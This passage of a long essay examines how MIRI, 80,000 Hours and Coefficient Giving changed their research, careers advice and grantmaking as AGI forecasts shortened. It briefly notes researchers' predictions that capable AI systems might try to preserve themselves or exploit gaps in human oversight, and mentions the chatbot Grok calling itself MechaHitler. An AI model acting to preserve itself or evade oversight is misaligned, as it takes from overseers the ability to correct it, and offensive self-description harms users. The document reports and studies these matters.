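One supporter drafted an open letter against the closure but decided not to publish it. After talking to the team, this person thought a separate organisation would be healthier, because the researchers could set their own agenda and raise their own money instead of working for an institute that had little hope in them. That organisation has been slow to form. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former members but received only a small amount, and most of them still had to apply for money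 separately.

The researchers kept publishing. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, lists two pieces by Demski on trust. Sam Eisenstat, also formerly at MIRI, developed a theory of concepts called condensation, part of a line of research on how two minds that divide up the world differently could translate each other's ideas. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote about cause and effect between detailed and coarser descriptions of the same thing. The researchers probably did some of the thinking behind these papers while MIRI was still paying them, so the papers don't prove that they can work as well without it. The survey names funders for many kinds of research, but none for agent foundations or tiling.

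Other small groups work on related questions. Alex Altair's group, Dovetail, tries to turn ideas such as agency into precise mathematics. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), Altair said it averaged two full-time people that year. He said the group might help others understand the problems well enough to avoid, postpone or solve them, but did not claim that it would solve alignment itself. It has since run a fellowship. Vanessa Kosoy leads three people who are building a mathematical theory of learning agents. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024 of $60,000 for Dovetail and $123,000 for Kosoy's group. The Center for AI Safety, whose much broader work includes testing AI models and helping with legislation, had $9.8 million.

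Some funders still paid for slow theory after MIRI closed its team. By 2025 Kosoy's funders included Coefficient Giving and two British public bodies, the AI Security Institute and ARIA, the agency that runs Safeguarded AI. Programmes for newcomers also gave some support. A donor who gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which backs basic research, wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that such research often fails but might be critical if AGI takes longer than he expects. He added that MATS, a training programme, also supports some agent foundations work.

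In 2026 AFFINE held a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty people, with Demski and Kosoy among the mentors. The organisers asked participants for ambitious theoretical work and promised not to judge them on their output. They think that work earns status and funding when outsiders can easily assess it, and that short programmes push newcomers towards problems they can finish in a few months. Participants did not believe the promise at first. A month later, when asked whether they would recommend the seminar, they gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10. The organisers most wanted participants to think more freely about the whole problem, and they admit that they cannot measure this.

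The organisers also argue for training theorists now, even if AGI is close. AI models are getting very good at well-specified problems, and Demski told them that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 was "over some sort of tipping point" for his own research. The organisers expect models to remain weaker at finding the right question, and they point out that it is hard for people to judge work they could not do themselves. If they are right, a few people who understand the problem become more useful as AI improves, and MIRI let its theorists go just before their tools got much better. Their argument depends on a forecast about what AI will find difficult, and many such forecasts have failed.

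### What a pause would be for

Some readers who objected to the closure accepted the case for a pause, but thought it was worthwhile only if people used the time for alignment research. One wrote that a year's delay achieves little if nobody makes progress on alignment during it. This reader wanted to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress, which would make even a thirty-year delay worthless if no research were done.

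The objection is strongest against the reason MIRI gave, that results would not come within the relevant timeframes, because a successful halt would lengthen those timeframes. A fifteen-year project is hopeless if AGI arrives in nine years but reasonable if governments hold AGI back for thirty. Even if MIRI thinks a halt is unlikely, it expects the theorists to be too late without one, whatever it pays them. Their work therefore matters mostly if the campaign for a halt succeeds, and MIRI should decide whether to support them with that case in mind.

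A better explanation for the closing is Soares and Yudkowsky's view, already in the January update, that people are not yet able enough to attempt alignment. They want a halt long enough to find ways of making humans more intelligent, perhaps by uploading, which means running a copy of a human mind on a computer. Those more capable people would then work on alignment. On this view, present-day theorists are unlikely to succeed however long governments hold AGI back, so MIRI loses little by letting them go.

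One reader replied that even then MIRI should want to hand these future researchers as much earlier work as possible. The strength of this reply depends on how long the halt would have to last. One commenter on MIRI's January update thought that raising intelligence by selecting embryos would take decades or generations, and that gene editing and uploading were not feasible within the next few decades. Another answered that people already know enough genetic variants to add about 30 IQ points to an embryo. Even if that is true, the child would need more than twenty years to grow up and learn the subject. Theorists working today could do a lot in that time, or at least find out which approaches fail.

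MIRI also seemed unlikely to work on enhancement itself. A commenter who asked whether it would help with exploratory research was told that it would more likely encourage others to do it. A reader of the EA Forum's copy of MIRI's update mentioned that someone there had just asked why EA funders paid for no such projects.

A MIRI staff member gave a narrower reason for the closure. MIRI's leaders did not have enough combined hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although the staff member thought it good on balance that the research existed. MIRI remained open to other alignment projects. Too little hope is a fair reason not to pay salaries, but a weaker reason to refuse fiscal sponsorship, which would have used money the team raised itself. Perhaps MIRI thought, as one reader suggested, that donors who disliked its politics would give more readily to a separate group, but it did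 not say so.

### Whether a few people could still make a breakthrough

The commenter who compared alignment researchers to the physicists hunting for the ether also argued that conceptual progress tends to come suddenly. From outside, one person seems to be doing something odd for a long time, then publishes and changes everybody's mind. Their examples were Einstein in 1905, Newton in his "year of wonders" and Darwin with *On the Origin of Species*. If alignment is like this, a funder can infer very little from a lack of visible progress. Losing a handful of people also matters a great deal if, as the commenter thought, very few have ever tried an original approach.

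These examples are better evidence for patience than for speed. Newton did his famous early work in the mid-1660s and published the *Principia* in 1687. Darwin thought of natural selection in 1838 and published it in 1859. Both theories took about twenty years to reach the public, but MIRI's median researcher expected AGI in nine. Einstein did his 1905 work while working as a patent clerk, so his case is weak evidence that theorists need an institute.

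The same comment also gives some support to closing the team, since its writer wanted more people to start from concepts unlike MIRI's. A donor who agreed might prefer to fund ten newcomers to the field over the researchers who had spent longest with MIRI's ideas. Bourgon's view that a breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction supports a similar conclusion. Still, neither argument explains why MIRI would stop funding its existing research and not fund the unfamiliar kind instead.

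Another commenter, who had argued with MIRI in 2011 because they thought it far too confident that it could solve alignment quickly, now suspected it was too confident in the opposite direction. Someone else pointed out that a bachelor's and a master's degree routinely take five or six years together, and that nobody had tried training alignment researchers for that long before giving up. AFFINE's month of training comes closest so far, and its organisers hope to add a longer fellowship.

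### Evidence of a loss

The team's best-known members were still publishing in 2025. They do not seem to have left the field, and their lines of research do not seem to have ended with nobody to take them up. Either would have been evidence of a serious loss. Work on tiling does depend heavily on one person, since *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names only Demski among its researchers. James Payor also had a small result on the problem that year.

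Better evidence would be a result that engineers needed and did not have because MIRI stopped funding the work. Companies already train new models partly on the output of older ones, and researchers worry that faults will pass from one generation to the next. This worry is close to Demski's question about successors, and the 2025 survey lists the same article, on keeping AI aligned through repeated self-improvement, under both subjects. A theory of tiling may therefore have a practical use. But no developer is known to have needed such a theory and lacked it, and it would be hard to show that the team would have finished one in time.

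The best-documented harms are the time Demski lost in 2024 and the insecurity that followed. But he is freer to discuss his work in public, which he believes makes research faster. It is too early to say whether new people will take up the subject. AFFINE has planned a second seminar for January and requested enough funding to pay its core team the minimum wage for two months while they prepare.

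## 80,000 Hours' move from many causes to AGI

MIRI changed what its own staff worked on. 80,000 Hours mainly tries to influence other people's careers, so when it narrowed its focus to AGI in March 2025, the change also affected its readers and the groups that sent newcomers to it for advice.

### A careers adviser for many causes

Benjamin Todd and Will MacAskill started 80,000 Hours around 2011 and named it after the number of hours in a full-time career. In 2017 two of its staff told Conn, in *Choosing a Career to Tackle the World's Biggest Problems*, that they had written a career guide and coached some readers individually. The problems they recommended included poverty in developing countries, factory farming, nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI. One route they suggested was "earning to give", which means taking a very well-paid job and donating much of the income.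 By 2024 the organisation also had a podcast and a job board that listed about 5,500 vacancies a year.

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, long before the pivot, and its advisers already gave priority to people interested in it. Its podcast covered a wider mix of topics, with about 12 of the 38 episodes on the main feed in 2024 devoted to AI. The organisation was also one of the main ways people discovered effective altruism. In the movement's 2024 survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, a larger share than named anything else.

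### The announcement

80,000 Hours announced its plan in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, published on its website and the EA Forum. It would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people could still influence them, and 80,000 Hours thought it could bring in more people while that was true.

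80,000 Hours based its 2030 date on the Metaculus forecast, an analysis by the research group Epoch of what might limit the growth of AI models, the opinions of people inside AI companies, and a report whose writer was about to join 80,000 Hours. One commenter objected strongly to the Metaculus forecast. An AI could meet its criteria by passing a few tests, including coding and general knowledge, and assembling a complicated model car, and none of those tasks takes days or weeks, as much real work does. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the question was a mediocre stand-in for AGI and said he had included it mainly to show how far opinion had moved. He added that his staff mostly used a definition from Google DeepMind, and that strategically important abilities might arrive before AGI, for instance if AI automated AI research. The evidence for 2030 was weaker than the list of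 sources suggested, but the plan depended only on that date being plausible.

The organisation set four priorities for 2025. It planned to improve its understanding of how to make AI development go well, tell people why and how to help, connect them with useful jobs, and build a faster culture with more automation.

80,000 Hours said it would keep its existing articles and recordings online, though those on other subjects might be less prominent. Its job board would still list jobs in other fields but set a higher bar for them, which mostly affected global health, animal welfare and climate change. It would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and less to build the effective altruism community, and it told readers not to expect new articles on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future. It would judge new work by how much the work would help AI go better, so an article on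 pandemics could qualify if AI made pandemics more dangerous.

The organisation said it made these cuts because it did not have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and a writer working on malaria would have less time to write about AI. Adding a vacancy to the job board took very little staff time by comparison, so the board changed less than the website.

In a reply in the comments, Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast team tentatively expected about 80% of the podcast's releases over the following two years to focus on AI, up from roughly a third in 2024. She was sorry to do fewer episodes on subjects such as global health and the suffering of wild animals. Critics sometimes quote the 80% as the share of all new content, but it covers only the podcast. The rule for articles was stricter, although it allowed for subjects that overlap with AI.

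### The critics and the replies

Many commenters approved, and several admired the staff for making an awkward decision because they thought it was right. Others were upset by how they heard about it. A student who used the site to introduce people to effective altruism wrote that they knew of no warning or public consultation. Notice would have given other careers advisers time to prepare and university groups time to rework courses built on the site's articles. Another reader doubted that notice would have done much more than soften the shock.

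A commenter who found the announcement tone deaf said it ignored the most obvious costs and the feelings of people whose work it seemed to sideline. Bowerman apologised and said he wished he had done more to reduce the hurt. Arden Koehler, who led the website team and had reviewed the text, regretted not showing more of the thought behind it. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, said 80,000 Hours had been talking about the change for more than a year. The staff had a weaker answer on consultation. They said they had published the strategy so that others could assess it and coordinate, but they had already made the decision.

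A more serious objection was that people would lose a route into other causes. An organiser at the University of Chicago said their group asked everyone who finished its introductory course to apply for a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser, but would probably stop. Someone else said that sending newcomers there now would feel like a bait and switch. A third person replied that it was better for the advisers to be open about their preference than to appear neutral. The volunteer who had managed the guide's French translation described an experience that counts against the pivot even if only AI matters. They had found effective altruism while looking for general advice on doing good and would have skipped a website about AI, but years later they gave the largest part of their donations to AI work.

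Staff accepted part of this. Messinger called the likely loss of newcomers "definitely a hit", though she thought it worth taking. Koehler agreed that the audience might shrink, but hoped to reach older people who respond to urgency. Bowerman said the organisation's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems and that recruiting for effective altruism was never the aim. He may be right about the aim, but the organisation still recruited many people, according to the 2024 survey.

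Several people wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its old form and open an AI service under another name. The staff had considered a second website. Koehler leaned against this because a new site would need time to build an audience, and because readers of the main site would still not learn what the staff thought most urgent.

One commenter argued that 80,000 Hours should keep advising on all causes, because some organisation should do so and it was the best suited. Another argued that it should switch to AI, because somebody had to give good advice on AI careers immediately and only 80,000 Hours could do that quickly. Both arguments are valid, and choosing between them depends on which gap another group could fill sooner. If AGI is five years away, the second looks better, because Probably Good already advised on several causes and Animal Advocacy Careers covered animal welfare. If it is twenty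 years away, the first looks better, because 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building a reputation among people with no particular interest in AI, and a new AI service would have had time to grow beside it.

A commenter who worked on AI full time made a different point, that timelines had become shorter but AGI had not obviously become more likely to destroy humanity. The distinction is fair, because the case for ranking AI first depends on the size of the danger, and 80,000 Hours had accepted that case in 2016. The shorter timeline was its reason for hurrying and for dropping work it had previously done alongside AI.

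Some people who thought AI was more dangerous than 80,000 Hours did also objected. One said that "helping the transition to AGI go well" assumes that a safe route exists, and that the organisation had done harm by encouraging talented people to join AI companies, which had gone on racing. The critic wanted it to campaign for a shutdown, as MIRI does. Koehler replied that the new focus included research on how a pause could work, but that she thought alignment was less hopeless, and a worldwide halt less likely, than the critic did. Later, when 80,000 Hours launched a video channel about AI, a reader asked why its job board still advertised jobs at companies developing AGI.

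By autumn 2026 the organisation had moved somewhat closer to these critics' position. In October it published a post by Rodriguez on ways to slow AI development and one by Wiblin urging staff at AI companies to consider whether their projects were their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

A commenter asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI levelled off at an impressive but unremarkable standard. Koehler accepted that its reputation might suffer. She wrote that this slowdown would be worse for the organisation's influence but better for the world, and that she would still be glad to have said what the staff believed. Someone else observed that people seldom mention the credit 80,000 Hours would earn if it were right.

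### Results since the announcement

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours published a report on the period from 2023 to mid-2025 and warned that its brevity made it more positive than a fuller review would be. Staff thought the pivot had raised energy and excitement within the organisation. Some of the growth in the figures below began before the pivot or had other causes.

| Measure | 2024 | After the announcement |
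|---|---|---|
| Staff | 36.8, counting contractors | 50 primary staff in early 2026 |
| Podcast listening and viewing | about 375,000 hours | 560,000 hours a year, at the rate of June 2025 |
| Headhunting searches | 129 in the year | 187 in one quarter of 2026 |
| Advice calls | 1,317 | about 300 planned for the first quarter of 2026 |

Video brought in most of the new audience. The organisation had decided on a video programme in mid-2024 and moved the podcast to video late that year, so it would probably have grown on YouTube even without the new strategy. Its new channel, AI in Context, launched in July 2025 with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario. The film got nearly two million views in a week and had 5.1 million by the time of the review. A second film, about an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, passed three million views by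 early 2026.

The video team began with a story because it thought strangers would watch one before they trusted the people telling it. A viewer objected that specific predictions need more trust than an abstract argument with its assumptions stated. The view counts support the team's judgment about what people will watch, but they don't measure whether viewers believed the story or did anything afterwards.

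By the review's figures, each hour of attention cost about $15 in 2022 and $18 in 2024. Attention in the first part of 2025 was more than double the total for all of 2024, so the cost per hour has very likely fallen. But an hour spent watching a YouTube film may be worth less than an hour spent reading the career guide, and according to the review, the podcast's YouTube audience might be less engaged than its listeners elsewhere.

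Shorter timelines had a clearer effect on headhunting. 80,000 Hours paused this service in 2021, partly because it seemed less cost-effective than advice calls. It restarted the service in 2023 because it knew more candidates, there were more jobs to fill, and it thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, which made quick results more valuable. A good search can produce a hire within months. Expectations about AI had therefore already changed the organisation's work two years before the public announcement.

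From 2023 to mid-2025 its headhunters ran 491 searches and knew of 24 hires in which a search had made some difference, about one for every twenty searches. An automated version launched in April 2025 cut the human work per search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes, and the team ran 100 searches in one quarter, up from a previous record of 47. The review reported great uncertainty about how well the automated searches compared with human ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025, the team had since turned to searches in which a person works with the AI, because it preferred a few excellent lists for the most important employers to many good ones.

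In August 2026 Lucia De Santis, who coordinated a hiring notice for the organisation, reported that its headhunting service had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. The service had 16,000 candidates in its database, yet about half of the people hired for the jobs it was trying to fill had never been in it. This gives the critics some support, because the headhunters don't know of enough people, and a website for anyone who wants to do good is one way to meet them before they have chosen a field.

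The job board still lists jobs in other causes, so its results are a weaker test of the pivot. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 placements it had not previously counted. Among the 45 employers with usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates, but the number of weak applicants had grown. Website visits fell in 2025, which the organisation attributed to a cut in marketing. It had cut paid advertising because the ads brought in too few promising people for their cost, not because of when it expected AGI.

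80,000 Hours claims on its *About* page that it has helped more than 1,000 people move into work on AI risk. It does not date these moves, so the total cannot show whether they became more common after March 2025. The organisation also publishes less about its work than it used to. As of September 2026, the latest entry in its *Organisational reviews* was the short update on late 2025. These updates count views, leads and placements, but not the newcomers who went on to another cause or gave up.

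### When the forecasts lengthened

Forecasters moved their AGI dates later in the second half of 2025. Through January 2026, the 80,000 Hours website still described AGI as plausible "by 2030". It then changed this to "within the next decade" and explained the change in a footnote. Staff still considered 2030 plausible, but they now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gave neither period more than a 50% chance. The EA Forum post kept the original date, so both versions are in circulation. The footnote doesn't give exact probabilities, so 10% before 2030 and 12% between 2030 and 2035 would fit it as well as 40% and 45%.

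The organisation openly discussed the evidence against its first date, and Wiblin devoted an episode of its podcast to why forecasts had swung, but its plan stayed the same. It went on hiring, and it added two chapters on AI to the new edition of its career guide, which Penguin Random House was due to publish in May 2026. In its strategy of that month, 80,000 Hours (2026) described its focus as existential-scale threats from advanced AI, including AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power among people, and biological risks that AI makes worse. It expected AI that could do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks "likely by 2040" and potentially much sooner. It said in a note that it had chosen a conservative date so that the page would not go out of date quickly.

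Keeping the plan was reasonable, because a delay of a few years does not restore the case for writing about malaria if AI was already the top priority. The delay should change some of the advice, though, by making a six-year doctorate more attractive for people who want to work on AI, even if it doesn't affect whether they should.

One reader of the original announcement had foreseen that the expected date of AGI might change. The reader asked 80,000 Hours to name conditions publicly, in advance, and to commit to ending its emergency focus on AGI and returning to many causes if any of them came true. Such conditions might include AI investment falling below a stated sum or models still failing a stated test in 2030. The reader hoped this would reassure people in other causes that AI safety could not take over the movement permanently.

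80,000 Hours had said that it planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong, that it would need fairly strong reasons to change direction, and that it would revisit its priorities after 2025. In its May 2026 strategy, it lists no such signs and says only that its activities would change if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem.

A written threshold would be harder to explain away than a general promise, particularly for an organisation that has since hired many people to work on AI. But it is difficult to choose one. The reader's test could not have failed before 2030, so it would have changed nothing in late 2025, and models may pass any given test long before they can do most jobs. Longer timelines would not automatically bring the other causes back either, since 80,000 Hours put AI first in 2016, when its staff expected AGI later. It said it dropped other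 subjects because it was short of staff, so a commitment tied to staff numbers might fit better. For example, it could promise to hire one writer for other causes once the AI team reached a certain size. But in May 2026, when 80,000 Hours had 50 people, Arden Koehler still described staff capacity as one of its biggest bottlenecks.

### The appeal of November 2026

Later in 2026 the organisation's message became much more urgent. All twelve newsletter posts listed in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* from 24 September to 30 November were about AI. In the last, *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez (2026) asked people working on other problems to move to AI safety, make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She thought AI companies might soon hand most of their research to their own models, in which case the world could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, though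 she said there might be more time.

The advice has changed as well as the tone. The 2025 announcement said that not everyone trying to maximise the good they do should work on AI, and a staff member told a worried commenter that it was "incredibly valuable" for work on existing suffering to continue. Rodriguez used to answer "maybe" when people in other fields asked whether to switch, but she now says they can go back to their old work if the world gets through this.

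Rodriguez's argument for hurrying uses arithmetic from Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on projects for short timelines. Rodriguez disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of her organisation's biggest funders. People with a year left who need three months to change jobs have nine useful months, so each month of delay reduces what they could do by a ninth. With ten years left, a month's delay reduces it by less than a hundredth, and a person might do better to spend a year training first.

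The advice therefore depends heavily on a date that most forecasters would not accept, and following it is a large sacrifice for someone who already does useful work. Rodriguez acknowledged that applicants might hear nothing back, because employers want candidates who already know the field and can direct their own work. Her colleagues find that a fair number of people give up when they see how much effort the change takes.

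## Coefficient Giving's preparations for short timelines

Claire Zabel, whose arithmetic Rodriguez used in her appeal, works for Coefficient Giving, which funds much of AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from August 2026 whose figures are partly guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants to the field at about $400 million and those of Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder, at about $60 million. 80,000 Hours dropped subjects because it was short of writers, but Coefficient Giving had more money every year and could prepare for an early AGI without dropping any cause. Most of what it did give up was because it had too few staff to decide who should get the money.

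### How Coefficient Giving chooses grants

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and want to give away their fortune in their lifetimes. Forbes India's *Change agents* put what remained in late 2025 at roughly $21 billion. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures usually pays for them. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that the couple had always meant other donors to use the staff's research too. Other donors supplied about 15% of the money Coefficient Giving raised or directed in 2024, and more than $200 million in 2025.

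Coefficient Giving's staff choose causes before they choose grants. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, chief executive Alexander Berger (2025) explained that they look for problems that seriously affect many people, that other donors neglect, and that money can help address. They then try to make the last dollar in each cause do about the same amount of good, so if another dollar would achieve more in malaria than in AI, money should move to malaria. Under this rule, a project deserves funding if it is cost-effective enough, whether or not it fits the funder's own plans.

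AI met these criteria in 2015, when few other donors were interested. In 2016 Coefficient Giving's staff estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, according to *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. Short timelines therefore can't explain why the organisation funds AI safety, though they may explain why it sped up.

In August 2025, before the changes, the *Request for proposals* from Open Philanthropy's governance team asked applicants to spend no more than an hour on a short form, and staff aimed to answer within three weeks. They looked first for a believable way the project could reduce the risk of catastrophe, then at the applicant's record and judgment. Promising applicants went on to a full review, which also covered cost and what might go wrong. A new grantee typically received $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and a larger grant later if the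 work went well. Starting with smaller grants limits the loss from a bad choice, but a good group may need several years to become large.

### Berger's change of view

Berger worked mainly on global health for most of his time at Coefficient Giving. He was glad that colleagues were working on AI risk but at first doubted that it was as important or tractable as they thought. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO*, published in March 2026, he wrote that he had started each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, but it had not, and people with short timelines had predicted events much better than he had. He now regarded continued fast progress as the default.

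He gave no date or number of years. He admitted that extrapolating from recent gains is how bubbles form, and joked that timelines seem to lengthen every summer and shorten every winter.

Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, took over its AI work in March 2025. In September 2026 she wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years. She said her own timelines had shortened because of AI agents that write software, the revenue of the AI companies and her daily use of the models. She was still uncertain, and thought most of the organisation's work was worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

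In March 2025, Berger called it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster. By 2026, he and Oehlsen were spending faster, and both gave shorter timelines as part of the reason. Coefficient Giving was less exact about this than MIRI was with its staff poll.

### Zabel's team

Coefficient Giving's planning for short timelines began on a small scale in 2024, when Ajeya Cotra, who had managed its technical safety grants, decided to concentrate on tracking AI abilities and preparing for transformative AI within a few years. Early in 2025 the leadership set a goal of being able to respond faster if that happened. Claire Zabel, who had run the organisation's field-building grants from 2018 to 2024, came to lead this work. She is now managing director of the Short Timelines Special Projects team, which, according to Coefficient Giving's page *Claire Zabel*, looks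 for and carries out new projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI came soon.

The other AI teams each cover a subject, and together they hedge between early and late dates for AGI. Zabel's team is the only one that plans solely for early dates. A funder convinced that AGI was two years away would not need a separate team for this, because all its staff would be doing that work.

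It is hard to tell what the team has achieved. In March 2026 Zabel was still recruiting and sorting through possible projects. Neither Berger's letter nor Oehlsen's statement gave the team's budget or named a project it had started.

Coefficient Giving also lost people who had thought hardest about when AGI might come and what would follow. Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith all left in 2025. Berger was sad to lose them but pleased that research groups such as Forethought and METR could now do this kind of research. He also saw a growing need for researchers who could turn it into grants. He wrote that a good theoretical paper on how AI could help with safety research still needs a lot of development before it becomes a funding plan. He was considering rebuilding an AI research team in 2026.

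### Why technical safety grants tripled

Coefficient Giving raised its giving for technical safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Shorter timelines were only part of the reason. In March 2025 Berger said the earlier rate had been too slow, which he attributed to difficulty hiring senior people and disappointing results from earlier technical grants. After a search for an experienced outsider to run the programme failed, Peter Favaloro, an existing staff member, took it over in late 2024.

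Berger also thought his staff had been slow to notice that better AI made safety research more productive. Researchers had long predicted that capable systems might try to preserve themselves or exploit gaps in human oversight. With stronger models, they could begin to test these predictions and then try remedies. He called the evidence so far suggestive but not conclusive.

Early in 2025 Favaloro's team published a request for proposals and aimed to allocate at least $40 million within a few months. Coefficient Giving changed its approval process for this call so that the team could move faster, and other teams considered doing the same. By September 2026 a typical grant needed the active approval of only one person besides the investigator. In one case staff approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting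 up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Much of the increase in spending in 2025 would have made sense even if AGI were forty years away, since the organisation thought it had been spending too little, had found somebody to run the programme and saw better research to fund. The faster approvals had more to do with short timelines, because a few months' wait matters little to a funder who expects to have decades.

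### From answering applications to founding groups

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the AI governance and policy team, wrote in May 2026 that as his colleagues' timelines shortened, they had shifted towards creating organisations, rather than only waiting for proposals or renewing the grants of groups they already supported. Important gaps remained for which nobody had sent a good application. With twenty years left, a funder could reasonably expect someone to propose filling them eventually.

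The staff work out a strategy for one area, such as the security of AI companies, and ask what is missing. Muehlhauser's examples included a credible scorecard that grades AI companies, more independent auditors with special expertise, and technology for checking that parties to an agreement are keeping it. The staff then outline an organisation that would fill the gap and look for someone to run it. Many suitable people already have good jobs and have not thought of applying. Finally, the staff help the founder start quickly and on a large scale. While the governance call was still open, Muehlhauser was already advertising for recruiters to help with this search, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*.

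In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited founders to come forward through *Project Tailwind*. It also recruited talent scouts and offered a reward for referring a successful founder. The organisers said that aviation has accident investigators and finance has independent auditors, but AI had nothing similar until recently.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the project describes three stages of funding:

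| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | develop and test an idea over 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | launch an organisation over 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | establish or expand a major organisation |

A founder whose idea goes well can ask for seed money after only three months. This is a large change from the governance call, in which Coefficient Giving generally discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims and advised founders to start with a narrow one. It has also begun to give new organisations large grants from the start. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

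Founding a group takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application or renewing a grant. Muehlhauser said that his colleagues had to close a request for proposals to make the shift, though they would rather have had enough staff for both. This was evidently the governance request. The organisation had hoped to keep it open indefinitely, but a listing of Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* gave 25 January 2026 as the deadline. Project Tailwind again lets some outsiders propose work, since it welcomes ideas that are not on its list. It is less useful to a legal scholar who wants a year's salary to write about liability for AI accidents and does not want to run anything.

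Berger also warned of what he called the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder can come to think it has all the answers and treat its grantees almost as subcontractors. Under the old rule, a group with an unfashionable plan could get money if the plan seemed cost-effective. When the staff choose the gap, the design and the founder, a mistake in their understanding of the problem affects all three.

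New groups also take time to become useful. Berger expected the groups his staff were setting up to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028. MATS received its first $250,000 from the funder in 2019, when it was a student side project, and took several years to become important. Founding groups therefore suits a planner who thinks AGI is at least two or three years away. On Rodriguez's much shorter estimate, larger grants to existing groups look better.

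### From Berger's warning to a billion dollars

In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. In May Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, with more from other donors. By September Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building, including $352 million it had committed in August.

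| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety alone | $46 million | $157 million | no separate figure |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| AI governance | no published total | no published total | no published total |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

Berger's statement was a warning rather than a forecast, and he hoped it would be wrong. New groups compete with existing ones for the same staff hours. He said he would choose longer-term growth over a higher total in 2026 if he had to.

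The choice turned out to be less stark, probably because the organisation found ways to move more money with the same staff. In the spring George Rosenfeld, Oehlsen's deputy, and Ryan Fugate led a project to speed up grantmaking. Grants also became much larger. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving's global catastrophic risk teams have ever made date from 2026. Investigating a $70 million renewal surely takes less time than investigating seventy $1 million grants. Good Ventures was also eager to give faster.

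The billion is money promised, which the recipients will spend over several years. Redwood Research, for example, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Resolution and Redwood together account for more than a fifth of the expected total, so a few decisions can change the yearly figure greatly.

### Governance

There is no public figure for how much of the money went to governance in 2024, 2025 or 2026. The 2025 amount cannot be found by subtracting the $351 million for the other AI work from the bulletin's estimate of $400 million, because that estimate covers public grants from two funds, one of which is not only for AI, and leaves out grants that were never announced.

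Individual grants show only that the sums are substantial. In April 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received $11.5 million for two years (Good Ventures, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, 2025). Open Philanthropy gave $6 million to RAND, a research institute, whose president assigned the money to its centre for technology and security policy. In 2026 Muehlhauser and a colleague recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch, more than double what it had received in the previous four years. Much of Epoch's work is measurement, and only some of it bears directly on rules.

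Some evidence suggests that Coefficient Giving turned towards near-term governance. A scorecard of AI companies or a new auditing firm could be useful within a year or two. Coefficient Giving also hired Caleb Watney to lead its work on American AI policy, which Muehlhauser's team had run. Watney is building a group of grantmakers and "policy entrepreneurs" for this work.

The governance call had been practical from the start. Its six subjects included company safety policies, legal liability and technical governance, and only one was mainly about forecasting and strategy, so there was little long-term governance work to abandon. The announcement of Watney's appointment also included the argument that almost every policy goal depends on wiser and more capable institutions, and improving institutions is slow.

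Politics may explain the Washington hiring just as well as short timelines do. In 2020 Muehlhauser was unsure whether tighter regulation of AI would reduce the risk of catastrophe or increase it. In 2025 Berger called 2024 a disappointing year for policy, in which an organised lobby against safety rules had appeared and the debate had become polarised. A funder might well want a specialist in Washington for that reason. Without yearly totals, outsiders cannot tell whether near-term governance received a larger share of the money.

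### Changes that had other causes

Critics sometimes count other changes at Coefficient Giving as part of the same pivot. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several small causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and said it would not expand into new ones by default. According to one reader, the causes included wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and research on whether digital minds could matter morally.

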